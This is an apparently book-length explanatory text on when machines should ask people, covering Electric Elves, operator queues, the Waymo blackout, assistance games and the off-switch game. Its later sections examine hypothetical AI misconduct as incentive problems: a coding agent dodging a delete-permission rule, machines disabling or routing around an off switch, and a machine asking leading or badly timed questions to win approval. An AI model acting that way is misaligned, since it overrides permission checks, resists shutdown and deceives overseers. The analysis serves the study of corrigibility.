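A machine that has asked a question needs a rule for when to stop waiting. The obvious rules are to wait until the person answers or to give up after a fixed time. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes what happened when a research group in California tried both on its own members in an early version of Electric Elves. Each member had a software agent called Friday, which rearranged meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers.

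Friday most often had to decide whether its user would make it to a meeting on time. At first, it learned from past answers when to ask the user, and once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply. When no answer came, colleagues were left waiting in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly following a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

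People took five minutes on average to answer at their workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If the chance of a reply is the same in every minute, as Scerri and colleagues assumed in their model, about 63% of replies from a workstation arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of those from a handheld do. A five-minute limit was tolerable when the user was in the office, but it left Friday making most decisions by itself when the user was out.

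Their solution was a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence in which the agent can hand a decision to someone, take it back, and extend the time available in between. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself. D stands for a change that relieves the time pressure, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. The rover could gain time by searching a nearby room while it waits.

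For a strategy that waits until time *T* and then takes the decision back, the expected value is:

value = sum over *t* up to *T* of P(answer at *t*) × [Q(person) − W(*t*)] + P(no answer by *T*) × [Q(machine) − W(*T*)]

Q is the expected quality of a decision, and W(*t*) is the total penalty for having waited until *t*. The agent compares the resulting value for different strategies and times. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the modelled value was 14.8 for deciding alone, −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 for asking and then taking the decision back. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, the value was 14.6 whether the agent asked first or decided alone.

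Scerri and colleagues also proved that an agent should take a decision back if the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own. If every minute of waiting does the same harm and the chance of a reply never changes, the agent should either wait for as long as it takes or not ask at all. Suppose the rover loses only the time it spends waiting, and an answer has a 20% chance of arriving in any given minute. Another minute of waiting then has an expected gain of 0.2 × 10.2 = 2.04 minutes and uses up 1, however long the rover has already waited. If the chance is 5%, the expected gain is only 0.51 minutes, so the rover shouldn't ask.

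But silence usually does change the odds, because it suggests that the link has failed. Suppose the link had a 20% chance of being dead from the start. After seven minutes without a reply, the chance that it works has fallen from 80% to 46%. Waiting another minute would then save only 0.93 minutes on average, so the rover should take the detour. A heartbeat, a short automatic message that each end sends at regular intervals, would avoid most of that wait by revealing a dead link almost at once. The rover could then leave or look for a better signal. If the heartbeat continued and only the operator was silent, the rover could try someone else.

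Ten people used Electric Elves from June to December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. The new version planned with a Markov decision process, which is like the POMDP described earlier except that the machine can see the current state. It never repeated the old version's four worst mistakes, and its remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. Users could also set constraints, and some forbade their agents to act without asking in certain situations or to move meetings to lunchtime. The researchers tested the system on their own group and had no objective measure of the best decision, so the results are better evidence against the simple rules than for the new version's exact settings.

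The simulations also showed that Friday asked most often when the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting was moderate. When the penalty was very high, it decided alone, even though its decisions were poor, because the risk that the user wouldn't answer was too great. A person may therefore have the least say in the most urgent decisions unless someone has set a constraint beforehand.

### Choosing a fallback

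Whatever the rule for waiting, the machine needs a fallback, and none is safe everywhere.

| Fallback | Where it works | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | On the ground, out of the way | In traffic, near a spreading fire, or in a passage that rescuers need |
| Hold position in the air or water | During short interruptions | When the battery is low or other craft need the space |
| Return | Along a route known to be open | When the route has changed or leads back through the hazard |
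| Take the cautious option | Where a slower, safer choice exists | When the delay itself does harm |
| Go on within limits set beforehand | During a planned loss of contact | When conditions differ from those the limits assumed |

If nobody responds to one of Aurora's trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano's letter. Several other companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they can't reach their remote staff in time. The office objects that this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without the help it asked for. The same objection applies to any fallback. For example, if the rover can't tell whether the floor ahead will hold, its fallback shouldn't take it across that floor. Designers should therefore choose a fallback that doesn't depend on the missing information, though they have fewer options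 where the law prescribes what to do when communications fail.

Stopping also means that someone has to get the machine moving again. At Waymo, only the US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). If the link has failed, remote staff presumably can't move the car, so somebody has to travel to it.

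People can agree on a plan before an expected loss of contact. The military-network paper by Chan and colleagues gives the example of a drone that flies behind a mountain with its path and tasks already set until it reconnects. It also recommends ranking the ways to communicate as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency, and moving down the list as each one fails. A rover could start with live video, then drop to a still picture, then to a numbered choice in a few bytes, and use its fallback only when that fails too. For a very short outage, it may be better to carry on in a degraded state until the link returns than to switch.

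### Robots that carry the information

Where radio barely works, robots can carry the information themselves. *iHERO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for a team of robots that explores a building or cave and reports to a human operator. In the simulations, robots could communicate with each other or with the operator only within 3.5 metres and in direct line of sight. The operator sets a limit on how old the information may get, for example 120 seconds, and anything a robot maps must reach the operator within that time.

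The robots meet in pairs, merge their maps, and agree on when and where to meet next. Before they settle on a meeting, they check that

meeting time + travel time to the operator ≤ age limit + time of the oldest information the operator has.

For example, if the operator's oldest information dates from second 60 and the limit is 120 seconds, newer information must reach the operator by second 180. Two robots can agree to meet at second 140 if the operator is within 40 seconds' travel of the meeting point. If they can't arrange a meeting that leaves enough time to reach the operator, at least one of them visits the operator first.

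Robots that must keep the operator's information fresh have less time to explore. In a simulation, six robots covered all of a 50 by 30 metre office when the operator's information could be up to 240 seconds old, but only 53% of it when the limit was 120 seconds. The system kept within both limits, with the oldest information reaching 227 and 118 seconds. Under the stricter limit, the robots made six visits to the operator, and the last four added only 0%, 6%, 2% and 4% to the map because the robots spent most of their time travelling. A single robot moving at half a metre per second can go only 30 metres away if it must return within 120 seconds. Six robots that pass maps along could in theory extend the range to about 80 metres.

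The range grows if the operator can move too. In tests with four robots and a 150-second limit, the full iHERO system mapped all of a cave and two offices. With a stationary operator, it covered 92% of the cave, 77% of the small office and 70% of the large one. A simpler method in which each robot explored alone and returned in time covered 64–71%, with about three times as many visits. But a method that divided the robots into subgroups covered 85% of the small office, more than iHERO did with a stationary operator. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

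In iHERO the operator makes requests and the robots don't ask questions, but a question could travel on the same visits. The proven limit covers only how soon the robots' information reaches the operator, so a robot could not rely on it for the answer, which would need its own time allowance. In one run, a robot picked up an instruction from the operator at 134 seconds, and the other two robots received it at 176 and 207 seconds.

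### Interference and forged answers

An attacker may block the link or send a false answer. Authentication protects against forgery by letting the machine check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. May Mobility requires the vehicle and the software that contacts it to prove their identities to each other with digital certificates. The protection should also cover the query number and expiry time, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine "yes" and send it again later. Authentication doesn't prevent a genuine agent from giving a wrong answer, as happened with the school bus in Austin.

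Authentication doesn't prevent blocking either, so the machine should never treat silence as consent to something that needs approval. The robot in *Plan or not* took its proposed step if the volunteer did nothing for ten seconds, which is reasonable for choosing the next room in a simulation. If a machine used the same rule for a dangerous action, an attacker could trigger it by blocking the link for ten seconds. Stopping on silence is usually safer, but it lets an attacker halt the machine by blocking the link. If stopping would be dangerous, the designer needs a second way to communicate or a limited task that the machine can finish alone.

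People may not notice the interference. The military-network paper by Chan and colleagues reports that soldiers often don't realise their radios have a problem, and recommends automatic monitoring for sudden changes in delay, data loss and capacity. An operator's screen should also show how old its latest information is, because a frozen picture of a quiet corridor looks just like a live one.

### Testing with a bad link

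Chan and colleagues also propose a way to test systems on bad links. They would run a task on a fully working network, add each kind of fault separately, and then repeat the runs with the countermeasures switched on. They report no results, but the method suits a machine that asks questions. For the rover, engineers could:

1. Run a fixed set of scenarios on a perfect link and record the outcomes.
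2. Repeat them with added delay, then with reduced capacity, then with lost messages.
3. Cut the link at each stage of a query, including just after the operator presses "yes" and while the rover is acting on the answer.
4. Deliver answers late, twice, in the wrong order and without valid authentication.
5. Combine faults, such as a dead link and a low battery.

The engineers should record how often an answer arrives in time, how often the rover acts on an invalid one, and what happens after each fallback. They can put the share of answers that arrive in time directly into the rover's calculation, where the break-even point was 59%. Measuring rare errors takes many more tests. If the rover acts on no stale answers in 300 tests, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

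In a small test of this kind, Tian and colleagues disabled two of six simulated robots in a cave. When the first failed to appear at a meeting, its partner waited 20 seconds, assumed it was lost, and went to meet the next robot in the chain. The second failure was harder to repair because the robots on either side of the gap had no meeting arranged. They took 135 seconds from the failure to find each other, with the other robots passing messages between them. The remaining four robots finished the map, although the waiting can make the operator's information slightly older than the limit allows. Engineers setting such a limit should therefore allow for the time it takes to discover that a robot has failed.

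## How many machines can one person answer?

The rover's time budget allowed 200 seconds for the operator to notice its question. If one operator looks after many machines, they may spend much of that time answering the others. The wait grows far faster than the number of machines.

### A simple queue

Suppose each machine asks one question every ten minutes on average, at random times, and the operator answers 3 a minute on average, most of them quickly and a few slowly. In the standard model of such a queue (random, independent arrivals and exponentially distributed answer times), the mean wait in minutes, including the answer itself, is

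mean wait = 1 ÷ (answers per minute − questions per minute)

| Machines | Questions per minute | Operator's time in use | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 2 | 67% | 1 minute |
| 27 | 2.7 | 90% | 3.3 minutes |
| 29 | 2.9 | 97% | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 3 | 100% | Grows without limit |

With 27 machines, the operator is idle for a tenth of the time. Adding even a few more would leave little spare time to clear the backlog when several questions arrive close together.

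The row for 29 machines can't be right for machines that stop while they wait. At 2.9 questions a minute and a ten-minute wait, an average of 29 machines would be waiting, leaving none to ask questions. The formula suits software agents that do other work while they wait and keep asking questions. If each machine stops instead, and runs for an average of ten minutes between an answer and its next question, the mean wait is about 1.5 minutes with 30 machines and ten minutes with 60. The queue no longer grows forever, but the extra machines add very little, because three answers a minute, each allowing ten minutes of running, can keep at most 30 machines running on average.

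A machine that decides whether to ask based only on its own wait will ask too often. In the simple queue with 27 machines, one extra question adds about 33 minutes of waiting across the fleet, but the machine that asked waits only 3.3 of those minutes. The operator's answer was worth 10.2 minutes to the rover, so the rover would ask even though the fleet would lose more time than the answer was worth. With 20 machines, the same question adds only 3 minutes in total, so it is worth asking.

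Cutting needless questions can greatly shorten the wait for a busy operator. If one operator answers 27 machines and a fifth of their questions are needless, cutting those questions reduces the mean wait from 3.3 minutes to 1.2. Pooling operators also helps. When two operators share one queue from 54 machines, the mean wait is about 1.8 minutes rather than 3.3, because neither sits idle while questions pile up for the other.

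Waymo's remote agents answer requests from a shared queue, with about 43 cars for each agent on duty. Outsiders don't know how often the cars send requests, so they can't tell how close the queue normally is to its limit.

### The San Francisco power cut

The formula also assumes that the machines ask questions independently of each other. If all 20 ask at the same moment, the operator needs an average of 6 minutes and 40 seconds to answer them all, and the average machine waits 3.5 minutes for an answer.

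On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the late answers added to the congestion. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

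The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the cars' passenger service, asked for the number of stalled vehicles. Waymo at first declined, citing trade secrets, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) supplied the figures and a timeline in a filing. Some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Cars waiting for confirmation stood still at junctions, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service.

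Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic and congestion from the power cut, as well as dark traffic lights, caused some of the stops. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", but the figure in the filing is for stops, and one car could stop several times.

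According to the Authority's account of a March 2026 city hearing, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and at least three cars hindered emergency services. These cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the power cut.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a second cause, saying that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G mobile network failed. Waymo's explanation to the commission mentions only the surge in requests. Both could have contributed, but they need different remedies, because extra agents can't help a car that has no connection.

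Agents can also face a surge when cars stop resolving their own requests. Waymo says that its cars normally resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. If that share were 80% and an event made the cars wait for a person every time, agents would have five times as many requests to answer, even if the cars sent no more than usual. Waymo's filing says that cars wait at such junctions until an agent responds. The first version of Electric Elves used the same rule, with no time limit, and it left colleagues waiting.

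Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars in that region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told the hearing, according to Frances Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In effect, one person answers hundreds of identical questions in advance. This removes the backlog, but a mistake in that one answer would reach hundreds of cars. During the blackout, police directed traffic at some junctions, where a car that didn't request help would have been wrong to treat the light as a four-way stop and would have had to recognise the officer by itself.

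*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that critics wanted spare capacity. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand proof that the companies could cope with an earthquake. The commission and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said they were looking into the incident. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that its rulemaking needed to address.

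A draft of California's Senate Bill 1246 included a cap on the number of cars per person, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. A cap would address only part of the problem, because the queue depends on how many questions arrive. If 20 machines each ask a question every five minutes, they send four a minute, more than the operator in the example can answer. A cap also does little in a surge, when each machine suddenly asks many more questions.

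### Agents that can search, work or ask

Delay matters less if a machine can do something useful while it waits. Wang and colleagues modeled software agents that rely on the same person. In their running example, a purchasing manager has several agents, each handling one purchase and lacking a requirement such as the longest acceptable delivery time.

Wang and colleagues divide time into periods. In each period, an agent can search old records for the requirement or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on it. It can also have a question waiting for the manager, who has a fixed probability of being available in each period and can answer at most one question in that period. If a search finds the requirement before the manager answers, the agent withdraws its question. Wang and colleagues assign a cost to every period of delay, every search, every notification and every answer, and look for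 the plan with the lowest expected total cost.

Each failed search makes another less worthwhile. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the requirement, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but after two failures the next has a 14% chance. When the agent should stop searching and ask the operator depends on how disruptive a notification is. In one example, an agent with no other work asks at once if a notification is as bad as 1.5 periods of delay or less, but searches three times before asking if it is as bad as 8 periods.

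Letting an agent withdraw a question can make it ask more. In the model, an agent that can't withdraw a question has to stop searching once it has asked, so it may search before asking. If it can withdraw the question, it can ask immediately, work if the person is there, and search if not. In one example, this option lowered the expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raised the chance that the person had to answer, from 50% to 75%. A low number of questions is therefore poor evidence of good design.

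When several agents ask questions, the person needs to know which to answer first. Wang and colleagues proved that no score based only on a question's own urgency and the chance that its agent will find the answer alone can always give the best order. In their example, task A is urgent, and its answer has a 75% chance of being in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer has a 10% chance of being there. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can resolve it. With just A and B, the person should answer A first. With all three, the person should start with B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. A score computed from each task alone can't produce both orders, because A and B are the same in both cases.

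### The pairwise policy

The best plan for a whole group takes too long to compute exactly, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy approximates it in three steps:

1. Solve each task exactly as if it had the person to itself.
2. Solve every pair of tasks exactly with one shared person. The extra cost compared with two separate people is the pair's "price of shared attention".
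3. Estimate the future cost of the whole group as the sum of the single-task costs and all the pair prices, then choose the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. Repeat in every period.

For example, suppose two agents each have a question and can only wait for an answer. One question is four times as urgent as the other, and the person is available in half of the periods. The person answers the more urgent question first, which delays the other by an extra two periods on average. If each period of that delay costs one unit, the price of sharing is 2.

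On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the policy came within 0.07% of the optimum on average and within 1.87% in the worst case. On average, it did 18% better than always asking with the most urgent question first, 31% better than asking in random order, and 29% better than searching once and then asking.

Most of that saving comes from deciding well for each agent separately. A version that ignored the pairwise penalties was within 1.24% of the optimum on average. Including the penalties saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. This agrees with the simple queue, in which one question barely delays the others until the operator is busy.

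In a test with real language-model agents, GPT-6.1 Sol handled purchases in groups of four, and a script played the person. When searches were expensive, the pair prices saved 11% on average if the person was rarely available and nothing if the person was always available. The 11% average comes from only ten groups, and the saving varied widely among them.

The model's most important assumption is that every answer is correct, so load can delay an answer but can't make it worse. It also assumes that successful searches are always correct and that agents never act on a guess, though guessing would often be the best choice when a decision is easy to undo. The person's availability in one period is independent of their availability in the next, whereas real people tend to arrive, answer several questions and leave. When Wang and colleagues gave the policy an estimate of the person's availability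 that was 20 percentage points too low, the version without pair prices did slightly better.

### Bandits and bids

Earlier work on people supervising several robots offers simpler ways to share an operator. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Dahiya and others that treats choosing which robot to help as a "restless bandit" problem. "Bandit" comes from slot machines, and the operator can attend to only some of the robots at a time. The robots are "restless" because their condition changes even when nobody attends to them, so a robot left alone may free itself or get more stuck. The method gives each robot a number, the Whittle index, which is roughly the penalty on helping it now that would make leaving it alone equally good. The operator helps the robot with the highest number.

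An index is quick to compute and easy to explain, since each robot's number depends only on that robot. The three-task example shows what an index can miss when agents may find answers themselves, but Wang and colleagues found that approximate indices can still be useful. Answering in order of urgency is optimal in the special case where only the person can resolve the remaining questions and the agents have no work left.

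In 2024, Costen and others proposed a system in which robots bid for help from a shared operator. Each bid reflects both the direct benefit of the help and the value of learning how well the operator performs. This is an advantage over the pairwise policy, which assumes a perfect operator.

### Interruptions and batches

Wang and colleagues assign the same penalty to every interruption, whether it is the first or the fiftieth. People may tire or lose patience, as one of Fong's volunteers did. Alerts eased the workload in Jiang and colleagues' trial, but Fong's and Jiang's studies both gave each person a single machine, so they provide little evidence about someone who answers dozens.

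Firms already adjust to the load of requests. Wang and colleagues cite the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose AI customer-service agents can use a different threshold for passing a case to a person when staff are short. They also cite an internal Anthropic study that describes employees building tools to sort competing requests from their agents. A higher threshold spares busy staff, but at the busiest times agents will miss more cases that need a person.

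Batching reduces the time an operator spends switching between questions. Suppose that, of the 20 seconds each answer takes, the operator spends 12 understanding the scene and 8 deciding. Three questions about the same scene then take 36 seconds together instead of 60, which raises the operator's capacity from 3 answers a minute to 5. If the 27 machines work in the same building and ask about the same scene, two more questions arrive within about 45 seconds of the first, whereas waiting for two more from the same machine would take 20 minutes. Because batching delays the first question, urgent questions should go straight to the operator, while others can wait for a batch.

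### Approving out of habit

An operator can also shorten the queue by giving each question less thought. If the operator with 27 machines speeds up from 3 answers a minute to 4, the mean wait falls from 3.3 minutes to 46 seconds, a saving of about 2.6 minutes per question. For questions like the rover's, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.38 minutes, so the faster pace loses more time than it saves if accuracy falls from 90% to below about 83%.

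At the extreme, an operator who approves every request can get through almost any queue. If 70% of passages are clear, most of these approvals turn out to be right, but a rover that follows them loses 10 minutes more on average than if it had taken the detour without asking. Automation bias makes operators more likely to approve everything when the query suggests the answer. Needless questions have the same effect, because an operator who has approved a hundred harmless requests has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

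A company that judges its remote staff by response time would reward this operator. A better test is to plant some requests that the operator should refuse, at both quiet and busy times. If an operator refuses 45 of 50 when the queue is short but only 35 of 50 when it is long, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the machines need to send fewer requests or the company needs more operators. At 20 seconds each, the 100 test requests would take about half an hour of the operator's time.

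## Would a machine have a reason of its own to ask?

Waymo's cars asked for confirmation at dark traffic lights because engineers had added that step as a precaution. KnowNo asks because more than one option passes its threshold. Both follow a rule about asking. A machine can also ask because asking raises the expected value of its objective, the quantity its software is designed to maximise. This section uses "a reason of its own" only in that sense, and "prefers" means only that one option has a higher expected value than another.

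The difference matters when a machine can get around the rule. Suppose a coding agent must ask before it runs a delete command, and its objective is to finish quickly. Overwriting the file with an empty one has the same effect and needs no permission. An agent that searches for fast plans may find this workaround, because asking only slows it down. If asking raised the agent's expected score, it would gain nothing from the workaround.

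### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) represents the person's preferences, which the machine doesn't know, by a parameter, θ. The machine gives each possible θ a probability and updates these probabilities as it watches the person, while its objective stays the same. For example, a robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns to help the owner get coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

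Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best behaviour for both players reduces to solving a POMDP in which θ is part of the hidden state. The machine can then treat a question about preferences like any other action and ask when the benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking, so nobody has to write a rule telling the robot to ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

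The person also has a reason to be informative. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Without a robot to consider, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees this, and knew nothing about the person's preference beforehand, infers that a paperclip is worth between 0.5 and 1. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot learns that they have little preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Unlike the sensor model in *HARPS*, an assistance game allows for people who choose what to tell the machine based on what it will do next.

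Shah and colleagues (2020) compared assistance with the more common approach of learning a person's preferences and then acting on them. In their example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office, but it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need the same crust, so the robot can make that, wait for Alice to come home, and ask her before adding the filling. *Assistance with large language models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) summarises the argument that a machine which learns while it acts will ask only about preferences that matter to the task, and will keep its options open until it knows them. A robot that had to learn all of Alice's preferences first might also ask about irrelevant ones, such as what colour she would paint her house.

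Assistance games are hard to solve, and for years researchers tested them only in very small environments. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies used about ten possible preferences or fewer, while its Minecraft-like environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes the general problem as too slow to solve while a robot is running. It gives an exact solution for a narrower class of problems, in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty.

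### The off-switch game

A person who stops a machine also tells it something about what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when this information gives a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, the machine can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

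Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the person knows which.

1. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
2. Switching itself off yields 0.
3. Deferring to a person who never errs yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops every harmful action.

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, which is the value of the person's information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that a machine never loses by deferring to a person who always decides correctly, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

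Real people make mistakes. If the person judges rightly with probability *r*, deferring yields 0.6 × *r* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *r*) × 10, or 10*r* − 4. That is 5 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 1 for someone who tosses a coin. Deferring is better than acting for the machine only if *r* is above 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

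### What confidence does to the incentive

Let *p* be the machine's estimate of the probability that the action is good. With the same stakes, acting yields 20*p* − 10 and deferring yields 10(*p* + *r* − 1), so the machine does better by deferring only when *r*, the person's probability of being right, is greater than *p*.

| Machine's confidence | Acting | Deferring to a person who is always right | Deferring to a person who is right 90% of the time |
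|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

When the machine is 99% confident, even a perfect judge adds only 0.1 to its expected payoff. The original game has no penalty for asking, but any penalty above 0.1 would make this machine act without asking.

If the machine really is right 99% of the time, the person should want it to act alone. But an overconfident machine can act when it should defer. If it calculates a 99% chance of being right but is right only 60% of the time, it acts and earns 2 on average, when deferring to the 90% judge would have earned 5. It can't detect the mistake from its own calculation. Under this formula, a model that always states 100% confidence, as one of Pathak and Krishna's did for slipped objects, would never defer to anyone who could err.

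High stakes can restore the incentive to defer. Suppose the harmful outcome has a value of −1,000 instead of −10. For a machine that is 99% confident, the expected value of acting is then −0.1, while the expected value of deferring to the judge who is right 90% of the time is 7.9. This works only if the designer has assigned the harmful outcome a value of −1,000.

A designer can't solve the problem by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated machines with different amounts of uncertainty and found that they were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave the machines a stronger incentive to defer but made them less useful, and their usefulness fell faster when they had more actions to choose from.

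Their model of human error also assumes, optimistically, that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. Someone who is right 90% of the time with 10 points at stake would be right 55% of the time with 1 point at stake, and almost always right with 100. But the crew of the *Vincennes* misread an aircraft's altitude with 290 lives at stake. Time pressure can make people least accurate in the cases that matter most, and a machine that modeled this accurately would defer to them less in those cases.

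The game also assumes that the machine can learn about the person's wishes only from the person. Suppose it could disable the switch and then consult another source that is right 95% of the time. That would yield 5.5, compared with 5 for deferring to a person who is right 90% of the time, so the machine would disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the assumption as a further condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a person whose decisions are rational enough to be informative.

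### When the machine's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if the software contains a mistake about the reward itself. In his example, one action gives the person either 2 or −50, with equal odds, depending on their preferences. A safe action always gives 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, in which case the machine reads the −50 as +54.

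The faulty machine is uncertain about the person's preferences, as it should be under the theory, but it takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it values both possible outcomes above 1. In 5% of all cases the person loses 50 as a result, which lowers their average payoff by 2.5. They can never gain more than 2, so they lose on average however they play.

An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine calculates a higher payoff from carrying on. If engineers hard-wire the machine to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and switch the machine off if it does something else, which raises the average to 0.9. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work, it takes that route, and the average is negative again.

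Carey tried two repairs to the reward. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes the faulty machine stop, but it also makes a properly working one stop, so the person gets nothing. The second gives the machine exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the machine worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain, such as spare parts from the switch.

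Carey invented these numbers to show that a failure is possible, so they aren't evidence of how common it would be. His argument still undermines the idea that uncertainty about preferences can replace a working off switch. The uncertainty covers only the possibilities that programmers put in the model, and people need the switch most when the programmers have left something out. He recommended a small module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else, with code simple enough to verify. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove it. He thought such a design was feasible but did not provide one.

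*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many rounds. It counts a machine as corrigible, or open to correction, only if several conditions hold in every round. One is that the machine never disables, hides or presses the switch, and never makes a move that increases the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing. This condition is closer to a built-in rule than to an incentive that comes from the machine's doubt.

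Another reply is that training can reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, an argument *The Veto Variable* attributes to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Openness to correction could then become stable, with further training reinforcing it. The machine wouldn't need the right prior over human preferences, but the outcome would depend on whether its behaviour in training carried over to new situations.

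### Rewarding the request itself

*The Oversight Game* (2025) also puts the incentive to ask into a learned reward. At each step the machine either acts alone ("plays") or asks, and the person either trusts it or oversees the action. The off-switch game is a special case with one step, in which the person always oversees and either allows the action or switches the machine off. A machine trained this way can learn to ask when the risk is high and act alone when it is low. But its reason to ask depends on how well someone designed the reward, and design mistakes are hard to see, as with the rewards in *PACT* and in Jiang and colleagues' study.

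*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds costs for asking and for overseeing, and gives each side information that the other lacks. In this model, the request itself can be informative. Suppose only the machine can tell a routine situation from a hazardous one. Acting is worth 5 in the routine situation, which occurs 80% of the time, and −10 in the hazardous one. If the machine asks every time, the operator learns nothing from being asked and approves every action, because the average action is worth 2. If the machine asks only in the hazardous situation, the operator knows to stop the action when asked, and the average rises to 4 before costs. A machine that asked every time could also avoid this problem by explaining the hazard in its query, but only if the operator read the explanation.

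### Questions that steer the answer

The machine's incentives change if it is rewarded for the person's approval rather than for the outcome the person gets. In this example, the stakes are the original ones, and the machine gets 1 point for every "yes". The leading question biases the operator as much as the rover's did, so the operator correctly judges 95% of good actions but only 60% of harmful ones.

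| How the machine asks | Share of requests approved | Average value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 58% | 5 |
| Leading question | 73% | 4.1 |
| Any question, when the operator is too busy to look | 100% | 2 |

A designer may write a leading question by accident, but here the reward favours one. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more points, so the machine could learn to ask leading questions, or to ask at the busiest time, even if nobody intended this and the software contains no plan to deceive. The machine could also gain by influencing the goal itself. If a rover earns points for searches that its operator accepts as complete, it might ask, "Is it enough to check this corridor?", since a "yes" would make the job easier.

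In an assistance game, the machine would choose the neutral question, because its objective is the value in the last column. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method in which people rate a system's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF creates incentives for deceptive behaviour and that assistance games resolve this problem.

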